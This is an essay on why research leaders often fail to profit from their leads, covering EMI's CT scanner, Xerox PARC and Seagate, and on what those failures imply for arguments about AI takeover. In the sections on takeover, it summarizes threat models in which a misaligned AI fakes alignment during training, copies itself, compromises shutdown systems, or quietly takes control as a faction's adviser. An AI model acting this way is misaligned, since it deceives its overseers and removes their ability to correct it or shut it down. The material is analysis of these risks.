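# Why research leaders often fail to capitalize, and what that implies for AI takeover

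## The question and the ideas it rests on

An organization has a research lead when it is ahead of its rivals in knowledge or technical capability. It capitalizes on that lead by turning it into profit, market position or power, which many organizations never do. The usual example is Xerox PARC, the laboratory that built much of modern personal computing while other firms made most of the money. Business scholars have long studied such failures. Since 2008, these failures have also figured in a debate about whether an artificial intelligence much better at thinking than people could take control of the world.

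Many people who believe AI could take over argue that greater ability leads to control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, records one version of this argument. It holds that AI will surpass human intelligence, and that humans will be unable to control it or negotiate with it because a far more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a reason to find this plausible. Humans built Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider, and no other species did, because humans can plan, learn, communicate and cooperate in ways that other species can't. But he adds that people use these abilities "in the context of the culture and technology we inherit and create". Someone with a modern brain but no tools, teachers or trading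 partners would not build a city. So even on Carlsmith's account, thinking gives power only when combined with many other things, and it matters how many of them an AI would need and how hard they would be to get.

The economist Robin Hanson pressed this difficulty in November 2008, in a blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists with a business plan from a fictional company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep its main improvements to itself, and go on improving its tools until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance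 of success.

The closest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few people understood the coming technology as well as Engelbart did, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. His very large lead brought him very little power, though his case isn't a failed takeover because, as Hanson allows, he never said his group might take over the world. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to displace the rest of industry if nobody should have expected UberTool or Engelbart to do so.

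Yudkowsky's short answer was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this, together with advantages that build on earlier advantages, explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should accumulate advantage faster than human teams with tools.

### Discovering, making it work, and gaining from it

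Talk of "failing to capitalize" tends to blur three different achievements in Engelbart's story. The first is discovery. Engelbart knew in detail, long before others, what computer tools would look like. The second is turning a discovery into something that works, which means making it reliably useful to people other than its inventor, at a bearable cost. The third is gaining profit or power from the result, which an inventor can fail to do even after achieving the first two.

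Hanson's own diagnosis concerns the difficulty of making productive tools. Engelbart's tools worked well enough for a dramatic demonstration, but they did not make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that travelling in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. A firm whose product works perfectly but whose rivals copy it the next year has a different problem.

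What the story implies about AI depends heavily on which of these went wrong. If an AI cannot get its designs to work, it stays weak. If the designs work and everyone copies them, the world may change radically, but the AI's owner still won't control it. Copying offers little protection against someone who only wants to do damage, because a working weapon can do damage even if others have it too.

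A friction is anything that makes it slower or impossible to turn knowledge into results in the world, such as a missing factory, poor coordination, a manager with the wrong incentives, or the months a clinical trial takes. A cognitive edge is an advantage in thinking, planning and discovery, rather than in money, equipment, people or authority. The dispute is over how far frictions keep a cognitive edge from leading to control.

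### Takeover and the terms around it

Takeover means that an AI, or a small group using AI, gains control that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI-curated content distorts people's view of the world until they can no longer steer their own institutions. That could be very bad, but it is not takeover unless someone or something ends up in control. Inventors' failure to profit from their inventions is also poor evidence about this scenario, because it can happen without anyone profiting.

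The standard term for a position from which a takeover would succeed is a "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination, and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from that definition. Bostrom did not define the advantage as superior intelligence, and people dispute whether superior intelligence would produce it. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to stay safe from later attacks as well.

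Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, distinguishes the total capability of an AI program's copies from a decisive strategic advantage. Together, the copies could be able to do far more than the rest of humanity and still lack such an advantage, if they belonged to thousands of owners with different aims and so did not form one strategic unit. Grace thinks that this is the usual outcome for new technologies. She also separates whether a project attains a decisive strategic advantage from whether it would then use it. A project that has the advantage but doesn't use it has not yet taken over.

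A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Developers may specify an objective badly, so that the system pursues what they specified instead of what they meant. Or they may reward the right behavior in training without knowing why the system behaves that way. Many different goals can produce the same behavior in training but different behavior once the system is in use. A misaligned system need not be hostile or conscious. Rendall and colleagues worry most about harm as a by-product, as when a system consumes resources that people need. A weak system can also be misaligned, and the argument from frictions concerns a system's means of achieving its goals rather than the goals themselves.

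Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improvement making the next one easier. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, starts with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and lists Yudkowsky in 2007 as the first to use the term. People use it in at least two senses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI can design its own successor without human help, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories starts to compound. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the maximalist sense and adds "We are not there yet". In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that humans still chose the research goals, validated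 the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

Autonomy alone would not make progress accelerate. An AI might design its successor without human help, but the successor might find the next step harder than the last. Tom Davidson and colleagues, in one of the definitions Cunningham collects, say that growth becomes explosive only if the combined feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. An AI laboratory could therefore reach Clark's maximalist version without runaway growth, or see large, compounding gains in productivity while people still make the decisions.

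### Two ways a takeover could happen

A misaligned AI might take over for itself, or an AI company, or people inside one, might take over using a powerful AI that obeys them. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse call these dangers AI takeover and human takeover in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Much writing on the subject shifts between the two, which is unfortunate because they face very different frictions.

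A misaligned AI would begin with a cognitive edge but no bank account or legal standing, and it would run on computers whose owners could switch them off. It would have to acquire equipment and human help, probably while concealing its purpose. In a scenario MacAskill and Moorhouse sketch, the AI fakes good behavior in training, waits, and by the time anyone finds out has copied itself and compromised the systems that could shut it down. An AI company already has money, staff, customers, computers and the right to sign contracts. But it needs its AI to obey, and it faces the usual constraints on companies, including employees who may refuse to go along and a government that can step in.

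Experts also disagree about that last requirement. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort published opinions into three groups. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power, and assume that the developer can keep the system under control. Holders of the extinction doctrine largely share their expectations about the pace of progress but reject the assumption of control. Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without upending the existing economic and geopolitical order. The two takeover cases can therefore rest on the same forecast of how fast AI improves, but they differ on whom the AI serves.

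In practice the cases could overlap. In a comment on Grace's guide, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined an AI takeover that looks from outside like a war between human factions, one of which has the AI as its strategic adviser. When the war ends, the AI is in charge, though the leaders of that faction would have believed throughout that they were using it.

### The argument in four steps

The inference from business history to AI can be put like this:

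1. Research leaders often fail to capitalize.
2. They fail because of frictions that more intelligence does not remove.
3. The same frictions would bind an AI or its owner.
4. So a cognitive edge is less dangerous than it looks.

The premise that research leaders often fail to capitalize is a claim about frequency, so a handful of famous failures cannot establish it. People are more likely to retell the story of an inventor who lost everything than that of a firm that patented its research and profited. "Often" also allows for exceptions. An investor can rely on a rule that holds nine times in ten, but such a rule is much less reassuring if many AI systems or companies get the chance to take over, since one success would be enough.

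The argument depends mostly on the claim that more intelligence does not remove the frictions. The organizations that failed had research leads, so they knew things their rivals did not, but their people were not also far better than everyone else at thinking about sales, politics and managing people. Their failures are therefore direct evidence of how much superior knowledge helps an organization, but only indirect evidence of how much superior general ability would help.

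*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. If those domains include persuading, managing and negotiating, then a superintelligence by definition has the skills that brilliant laboratories have lacked, and would not face the friction that came from lacking them. Other frictions would remain. A chip factory takes time to build however clever its designer is, and outthinking a rival's generals does not remove the rival's army. But an AI could be superb at mathematics and engineering and mediocre at dealing with people. It would then have a large cognitive edge without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and it might resemble Engelbart's group fairly closely.

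Whether the same frictions would apply depends on whether the AI or its owner is trying to take control. A company that uses AI still has shareholders to satisfy and departments that compete for budget. A misaligned AI has neither, but it lacks nearly every asset that a company normally has. The premise could easily hold for only one of them.

The conclusion is comparative, and "less dangerous than it looks" can still mean dangerous. The remaining danger depends largely on whether a friction stops a takeover or only delays it. A delay helps only if rivals catch up in the meantime or somebody uses the time to intervene.

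### Where people part company

People who think that frictions are a real constraint largely accept the argument, because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and everyday practice. Rendall and colleagues attribute this point to sceptics of rapid change. Opponents hold that the frictions come from human organizations, with their office politics and divided loyalties, and that an AI or a workforce of AI copies would avoid most of them. Others say that it depends on which feedbacks are active, because a lead grows if its holder can use it to get further ahead and shrinks if the technology spreads to other users and makers.

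These camps overlap. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contributed a short dissent to Grace's guide, arguing that new technologies usually diffuse and that anyone who predicts a decisive strategic advantage from AI must therefore explain what makes AI unusual. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. Yet in the comments he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

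## Why inventors often lose the gains from their inventions

Christiano's point that new technologies usually diffuse is one part of an older explanation of why inventors lose out, which economists took surprisingly long to put together. The other part is that once rivals have the invention, who makes money from it depends on who has the factories, the sales force and the customers' trust.

In the 1940s Joseph Schumpeter observed that perfect competition would leave little reason to innovate, because rivals would copy every invention at once and drive its price down to its cost. But real rivals take time to copy. Winter (2006) points out in *The Logic of Appropriability* that an inventor who can sell for P what costs c to make earns P − c on every unit until the copies arrive, which may be enough to pay for the research. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow compared inventors' incentives under monopoly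 and under competition, but he assumed a perfect patent and a monopolist that did its own inventing. He therefore didn't have to consider how an outside inventor would divide the gains with a company whose factories the inventor needed. Winter credits David Teece's 1986 article "Profiting from Technological Innovation" with filling that gap.

An inventor can lose most of the gains from an invention and still profit. Suppose an invention costs C to make and is worth V to society, and the inventor keeps a share S of that value. In Winter's scheme, the inventor goes ahead if S × V is greater than C. An inventor who keeps 2% of a $10 billion gain receives $200 million, an excellent return on $50 million of research. But power over rivals depends on how much the inventor has compared with everyone else, and the other 98% of the gain has gone to other people.

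### What an invention needs besides the idea

Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 article, builds his explanation from appropriability, dominant designs and complementary assets.

Appropriability is how far an inventor can keep others from copying an invention and taking its gains. It depends on both the law and the technology. Patents protect new chemicals fairly well, but competitors can "invent around" many other patents at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell the product without revealing how to make it, as Coca-Cola does with its syrup. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, has almost no protection, since anyone who reads it can use it. Knowledge that people can write down also spreads more easily than tacit knowledge, which an expert has to demonstrate. Teece calls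 protection "tight" or "loose" and thinks tight protection is the exception.

A dominant design is the version of a product that a market settles on, such as the Model T Ford or the Douglas DC-3. Firms compete with very different designs until one becomes dominant, and then mostly on price, which favors whoever can produce cheaply. An inventor can therefore lose by committing to the wrong design too early. De Havilland's Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws. By then de Havilland had spent too much on production and lost too much of its reputation to switch to the kind of design that Boeing made standard, and it finished behind Douglas as well as Boeing. Tight protection against imitation would give an inventor time to try again, but under loose protection a follower can study the inventor's mistakes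 and bring out the winning version.

Complementary assets are the other things an invention needs to succeed, such as factories, distribution, service and trust. The most important distinction is whether they are generic or specialized. A running shoe factory is generic because a new shoe needs little new equipment apart from molds for the soles, so an inventor can hire such a factory from any of several owners. Specialized assets are tied to a particular innovation. Teece calls them "cospecialized" if they and the innovation depend on each other, as Mazda's rotary engine and the workshops equipped to repair it did. Inventors find it hard to get specialized assets by contract, because a supplier that builds them makes an investment it cannot undo, and a company that already owns the only suitable ones can demand most of the profit. That company may also learn the technology and become a competitor.

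Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2008), in *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation*, condense the framework into a table of who gets most of the value:

| | Generic assets | Specialized assets |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak protection** | Consumers | Owners of the assets, with a minority share for the innovator |
| **Strong protection** | The innovator | The innovator and the owners of the assets share it |

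When inventions are weakly protected and others hold the specialized assets needed to profit from them, Teece expects innovators to lose often, even if they follow the best strategy open to them.

### EMI and the CT scanner

His main example is the CT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements from many angles into a picture of a slice through the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British music and electronics company EMI, had the idea in 1967. Showing that it worked took very little money. *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021) puts the total funding at £69,000 up to the first scan of a living patient, on October 1, 1971.

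Few people in the field saw the value of the CT scanner at first. A group at Siemens had begun work on the same problem in 1967 but gave up because they thought the pictures would have to be about as sharp as ordinary X-rays, which was beyond the computers of the time. In February 1970, Hounsfield and a colleague from EMI's business side asked leading radiologists about the likely market and were strongly discouraged. Radiologists became more interested after Hounsfield presented pictures of patients' brains in New York in May 1972. That December, at the American radiologists' annual meeting, EMI took several orders, each with a nonrefundable deposit of $100,000.

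EMI entered the United States in 1973 and at first had the market to itself. Mitchell (1991), in *Playing leap-frog with Elephants*, gives the figures for the next few years:

| United States | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of CT scanners ($ million) | 7 | 20 | 80 | 160 | 360 |
| EMI's share (%) | 100 | 98 | 71 | 37 | 41 |
| Technicare's share (%) | 0 | 0 | 11 | 46 | 20 |
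| General Electric's share (%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 17 |

EMI's scanners were much more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so staff needed training. They also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, so hospitals needed quick repairs when one broke. But at the end of 1974 EMI had only five people selling and servicing scanners in the United States. Its factories also fell behind, until customers had to wait more than a year, and its American plant did not open until late 1976. EMI's patents did little to protect it. Most competitors ignored them, hoping that a court would strike them down or that they could settle. General Electric (GE), one of the first buyers of an EMI scanner, soon worked out, according to Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, how to build its own without infringing.

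Above all, EMI lacked a large organization for selling to hospitals, training their staff and keeping the machines running. GE had one. It had been in the X-ray business since the 1890s and ran the largest direct sales network in American radiology, and some hospitals habitually bought their equipment from it. Technicare, a leading maker of nuclear imaging machines, had a similar but smaller organization.

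GE began taking orders in 1976. EMI won back first place in 1977, but Technicare overtook it in 1978 and GE soon overtook Technicare. Meanwhile, American regulators had begun to require hospitals to get approval for expensive purchases, and the market shrank. Within EMI, the engineers in London wanted to improve a cheaper, slower design that suited British budgets, while the American staff bought a faster design, along with its engineers, from a company that was leaving the market. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize. EMI merged into Thorn Electrical Industries that year, and on April 30, 1980 the merged company sold its scanner business, most of it to GE.

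Missing assets do not explain all of this. GE's scanners at first produced images with ring-shaped flaws that many experts thought could never be fixed. GE's managers bet that their engineers could fix them, and the engineers did, so GE also won on engineering. But the fate of the other entrants supports Teece's account. Schulz and colleagues list 20 companies that entered the business in its first decade. Seven of the eight with established medical imaging businesses were still making scanners in the mid-1990s, compared with only one of the other twelve. Money can't have been the main difference, because the companies that left included the drug makers Pfizer and Searle, and Johnson & Johnson, which had bought Technicare.

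EMI might have done better with a partner. Teece suggests Siemens, and Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel think EMI should have licensed the scanner to GE. But a partner can become a competitor. EMI licensed Toshiba to manufacture its scanner in Japan, and by early 1978 Toshiba was developing its own scanner from the licensed design. Although EMI lost the industry, its patents eventually brought a large return on Hounsfield's £69,000. The merged company licensed them to every maker of CT scanners and earned many tens of millions of pounds.

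The IBM PC shows that the right assets can make an ordinary invention succeed. Neither its parts nor its design was advanced when IBM introduced it in 1981. But businesses trusted IBM's name, shops were willing to stock its machines, and IBM published enough technical information for others to build on. By mid-1983 buyers could choose from at least 3,000 hardware and software products for it. IBM then suffered from copying too, as other firms sold compatible machines.

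Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, adds that protection is especially weak for technologies with many uses. Their pioneers can typically collect only a tiny fraction of the value, because much of it arises in other firms' products. In AI, one of his examples, many deep-learning tools were open source, so he expected success to depend on complements such as large amounts of good training data. His reasoning applies less well to a developer that keeps its best models to itself.

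### Learning from other people's research

Copying an invention also takes ability. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for an organization's ability to recognize the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the organization already knows, much as students who know one programming language learn the next more effectively. Firms develop much of it as a by-product of their own research.

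Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already put the idea into an equation for the knowledge a firm gains:

z = M + γ(θ·ΣMⱼ + T)

Here z is the firm's new knowledge and M is its own spending on research. ΣMⱼ is its rivals' total research spending, and θ, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of their research that leaks out. T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities and government laboratories. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, also from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the leaked research and outside knowledge that the firm can use.

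Take an industry with two firms, and measure everything in units of research spending. The leader spends 100 and the follower spends 20. Let θ be 0.8 and T be 50, and suppose learning is easy enough for both firms to have a γ of 0.9.

- Leader: 100 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 20 + 50) = 159.4
- Follower: 20 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 50) = 137

The follower spends a fifth as much as the leader and gains 86% as much knowledge, mainly because it has much more to learn from the leader than the leader has to learn from it. With a γ of 0.2, it would gain only 46, or 29% of the leader's total. Secrecy would also hold it back. If γ is 0.9 for both firms but nothing leaks (θ = 0), the follower gains 65 and the leader 145. The follower still gains 45% as much as the leader because it can read what universities publish.

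A follower has to do its own research to get a high γ. In the model, γ rises with a firm's own research, though each further unit of research raises it by less. An extra unit adds 1 to the firm's knowledge directly and a further γ′ × (θ·ΣMⱼ + T) through better learning, where γ′ is the resulting increase in γ. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that leaks can encourage research as well as discourage it, because a firm needs research of its own to use what its rivals leak. Economists had generally thought that leaks discourage research, since rivals share the benefit.

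In their model, Cohen and Levinthal assume that the harder knowledge is to absorb, the more a firm's own research helps. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, point out that this fails when knowledge is very hard to absorb, because if a rival's work is nearly impossible to understand, a little more research of one's own will hardly help. The value of leaks also falls quickly as knowledge gets harder to absorb. Under a formula that Leahy and Neary take from other economists, if two equal firms keep no secrets and absorbing knowledge takes no effort, an extra unit of the rival's research is worth as much to a firm as an extra unit of its own. Halfway along the scale from effortless to impossible, it is worth only a fifth as much.

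Scanner companies differed in how well they learned from the designs they licensed. GE licensed a simple head scanner from a small Californian company in 1975, sold it briefly, and combined that experience with its own research to build a much faster machine. Pfizer licensed a design from Georgetown University but had no expertise in medical equipment. It had one good year but could not respond when other firms improved on the design, and by 1977 it was looking for a new one.

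Firms can also lose the ability to learn. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may not recognize when the field has become important, and by the time it does, catching up costs more. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". They think it helps explain why a number of calculator makers left the industry when electronics replaced electromechanical parts. Hiring experts or buying another company only partly solves the problem, since newcomers take time to learn how the firm works and what it needs. Aghion and Jaravel describe a similar problem for countries in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. A country far behind the technological frontier has more to copy but may have too few skilled people to copy it, so it can either catch up or fall further behind.

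In another paper titled *Absorptive Capacity* (2002), Shaker Zahra and Gerard George split the concept in two. Potential absorptive capacity is the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, and realized absorptive capacity is the ability to combine that knowledge with what the organization already knows and use it. EMI in its last years seems to have had much more of the potential kind than the realized kind. It had bought the faster scanner design and hired the people who understood it, but never brought a scanner of that type to market.

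### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Prior knowledge can also mislead. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) examines why established firms often fail at innovations that look minor. It distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of its architecture, or how the components fit together. In the paper's example, a company that makes large ceiling fans knows all about blades, motors and controls. A portable fan uses much the same parts, but its different size and layout change how the parts affect one another, and the company may know little about that.

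Once a design has settled, firms organize themselves around it, which causes trouble when the design changes. A fan company might have one group for motors and another for blades. The groups learn to discuss only the few questions that the standard design leaves open, and engineers learn which measurements they can safely ignore. This saves a lot of time while the architecture stays the same. If it changes, the people who need to talk are not in the habit of doing so, and they have learned to ignore the information they now need. Because the parts are familiar, they may not notice that anything is wrong.

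Henderson and Clark studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which a stencil called a mask touches the wafer. The next type, the proximity aligner, left a small gap between the mask and the wafer to make the mask last longer. It used much the same parts, but it had to set the gap far more accurately, and that affected the rest of the machine. Kasper added a proximity setting to its contact aligner. When customers complained about the results, its engineers blamed mistakes in the customers' processing. Canon then brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism for setting the gap. Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

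Kasper's engineers had Canon's machine in front of them, so secrecy played no part in this. They knew more about contact aligners than almost anyone, and they judged Canon's machine by the standards that had served them well for that older type. Those standards made the new mechanism seem unimportant. Siemens's researchers had made a similar mistake when they judged CT by sharpness, which radiologists had been trying to improve since 1895. CT pictures were blurry, but unlike ordinary X-rays, they showed soft tissue without other organs in the way.

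### The pull of existing customers

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen described firms that understood a new technology but still passed it up. His best evidence came from makers of computer disk drives. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, all but IBM's disk-drive operation had failed or been bought by 1995. Established firms had led the industry in "sustaining" technologies, which improve a product in ways that existing customers value, even when these were difficult and expensive. They struggled with "disruptive" technologies, which at first are worse by those customers' standards but appeal to other customers.

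Around 1980 the standard drive for large mainframe computers used disks 14 inches across. Mainframe makers wanted drives that held 300 megabytes or more. The first 8-inch drives held 10 to 40 megabytes, too little for mainframes, but makers of the smaller minicomputers wanted a compact drive. Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch model, and the rest did so about two years late. The capacity of 8-inch drives grew by more than 40% a year, much faster than the needs of mainframe users. By the mid-1980s the small drives were good enough for the cheaper mainframes, and eventually every maker that had specialized in 14-inch drives left the industry.

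In 1985, Seagate's engineers had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive, earlier than nearly all their competitors. The marketing staff showed them to Seagate's main customers, desktop computer makers, who weren't interested because they wanted more capacity at a lower price per megabyte. Sales forecasts were low, and managers cancelled the project. Former employees of Seagate and another drive maker then helped build Conner Peripherals, which sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers, where small size and low weight were worth paying for.

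The managers who turned the drive down were doing their jobs. Customers and investors supply the money, so projects that please them get staff and budgets. Other projects lose out in many small decisions, even if senior executives support them. The problem is worse at large companies. Christensen calculated that a company with sales of $40 million needs $8 million in new sales to grow by 20%, while one with sales of $4 billion needs $800 million. No brand-new market is that large, so a big company has good reason to wait. By the time the market is worth entering, other companies are already in it.

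Scholars disagree about how damaging such a mistake is. In *The Disruption Machine* (2014), the historian Jill Lepore criticized Christensen's choice of cases and pointed out that Seagate did well in the long run. It began selling 3.5-inch drives in 1988 and became one of the world's largest drive makers. Seagate lost the early market for portable drives because its incentives were wrong, but its factories and desktop customers gave it time to recover.

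### Four causes of failure

These mechanisms come down to four causes, though some cases involve more than one.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing assets | The firm has a working invention but lacks the factories, service or trust needed to sell it widely | EMI had too few people to sell and service scanners |
| Weak protection from copying | Others can reproduce the invention before the inventor has secured its position | GE built its own scanner after buying one from EMI |
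| Inability to take knowledge in | The firm cannot recognize, understand or apply what others have found | Kasper took Canon's aligner for a copy |
| Wrong incentives | The firm understands the opportunity, but its decision-makers have good reasons to prefer something else | Seagate cancelled its 3.5-inch drive |

De Havilland's choice of a bad design does not fit neatly under any of these reasons. Weak protection comes closest, because a well-protected inventor would have had time to correct the mistake.

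Missing assets and weak protection hurt a firm that is trying to exploit its invention. A firm may not try at all if it cannot absorb knowledge or has the wrong incentives, and these two problems more often explain why an established company misses what someone else has found. An inventor at a large company can face all four problems, which is one reason people explain the story of Xerox PARC in so many ways.

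In Teece's account, the established company tends to win because it owns what the newcomer needs, while in Christensen's, the newcomer tends to win because the established company is tied to its customers. They can both be right if the outcome depends on whether those customers want the new product. Hospitals that already bought X-ray machines from GE also wanted CT scanners, so GE's sales force and reputation helped it. Seagate's relationships with desktop computer makers were just as valuable, but those companies did not want a 3.5-inch drive, which gave Seagate a reason to ignore it.

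## Xerox PARC, and how typical it is

Xerox became a large company by capitalizing on a research lead. In the late 1950s the company, then called Haloid, had a copier, the Model 914, that made good copies on plain paper. Each machine cost about $2,000 to build, when a typical office copier sold for $300 and made 15 to 20 copies a day. Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to market it. IBM's consultants concluded that the 914 had "no future in the office-copying-equipment market". They might have been right if customers had had to buy the machine outright.

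*The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) describes how Haloid got around the price by leasing the machine from September 1959. The lease was $95 a month, which covered the first 2,000 copies, and each copy after that was 4 cents. Customers turned out to make about 2,000 copies a day. Over 20 working days, that brought in roughly $1,600 a month per machine, so a 914 could earn back its manufacturing cost in under six weeks, before service and supplies. By 1972 Xerox had revenues of $2.5 billion. Because it earned money on every copy, it wanted fast machines that large offices would use heavily. A later chief executive described the copies that a slow machine failed to make as "money plucked out of our pocket".

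By the end of the 1960s, Xerox's copier revenue was growing more slowly. According to *Entrepreneurial Spawning*, chief executive Peter McColough asked his head of research in 1969 to build a laboratory that would help Xerox become the dominant supplier of "information-intensive products". The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) opened the next year with a generous budget and few limits on what its researchers could explore. Xerox had also bought a computer maker, Scientific Data Systems, for about a billion dollars, but shut it down in 1975, just as PARC's computing work was becoming useful.

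### What Xerox did with PARC's inventions

PARC's researchers built the Alto, a personal computer with a graphical interface, which let people work with images on a screen instead of typing commands. They invented Ethernet, a way of linking the computers in a building, and were using it themselves by 1975. They also developed the laser printer and forerunners of Microsoft Word and of PostScript, a language for describing pages to a printer.

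Xerox brought out a high-speed laser printer in 1977, which Chesbrough and Rosenbloom say created a large and profitable new business. Xerox could sell and service the printer the way it did its copiers, because both were fast machines for big organizations.

The computers took longer to reach customers. A new office products division in Dallas started with a stand-alone word processor, while executives resisted products based on PARC's networks and workstations. Xerox sold its first system using Ethernet in 1979, to connect word processors and printers. In 1981 it introduced the Star, a workstation meant to be the center of an automated office. Each Star cost $16,995, but customers also needed the network and a shared printer, which brought the price of a system for three people to more than $100,000. The system didn't support other companies' equipment or software, so customers had to buy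 everything from Xerox.

Xerox sold the Star much as it sold copiers, mostly to very large companies and through its own sales force. By contrast, the IBM PC, which came out the same year, succeeded because shops stocked it and other firms could make hardware and software for it. Apple later used the graphical interface in the Macintosh, and Microsoft used it in Windows. Xerox had partly invited this, because its executives had PARC demonstrate its work to Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs. Xerox had invested in Apple and wanted closer ties.

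Chesbrough (2003), in *The Era of Open Innovation*, calls Ethernet and the graphical interface "false negatives", meaning projects that seem unpromising at first but turn out to be valuable. Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander's *Fumbling the Future* (1988) has the subtitle *How Xerox Invented, Then Ignored, the First Personal Computer*. "Ignored" seems too strong, since Xerox tried to capitalize on PARC's ideas by selling a $100,000 office system, but it did so late and in a form that few customers could use.

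### The companies that left Xerox

Some researchers thought Xerox was moving too slowly, or disliked its insistence on selling only complete systems, and left to start their own companies. Chesbrough (2003), in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, studied 35 companies that came out of Xerox's laboratories. To count, a company had to be legally separate from Xerox, use technology that a Xerox research center had worked on for at least a year, and employ at least one researcher who had left with it. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom looked more closely at six of them:

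| Company | What it brought from PARC | What it ended up selling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com (1979) | Ethernet | Network cards for IBM PCs, through independent dealers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Metaphor (1982) | Graphical tools for searching databases | Complete systems, through its own sales force | Sold to IBM in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| Adobe (1983) | Ideas behind PostScript | Software licensed to makers of computers and printers | Worth more than $15 billion in June 2000 |
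| SynOptics (1985) | Faster Ethernet | Networking products for wiring that customers already had | Commercial success |
| Documentum (1990) | Document management software | Software for customers' existing computers | Worth $323 million on its first day of trading in 1996 |
| LiveWorks (1992) | Electronic whiteboards | Complete systems, partly through Xerox's sales force | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions |

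The four successes all sold something that worked with other companies' equipment, while Metaphor and LiveWorks sold complete systems, as Xerox did with the Star. Six cases can't prove much, especially since Chesbrough and Rosenbloom picked them to show a variety of approaches. They also warn that it is circular to call a business plan good because the company succeeded. Some other spin-offs changed their plans and failed anyway.

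Adobe nearly made the same choice as Metaphor. Its founders, John Warnock and Charles Geschke, had argued inside Xerox for more than a year that PARC's page-description software should become an open standard. The head of the printing division answered that he couldn't see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. Yet when Warnock and Geschke left, they too planned to sell a complete publishing system, hardware included. Jobs told them he wanted only the software. They refused, but he later asked to license it, and licensing became Adobe's business.

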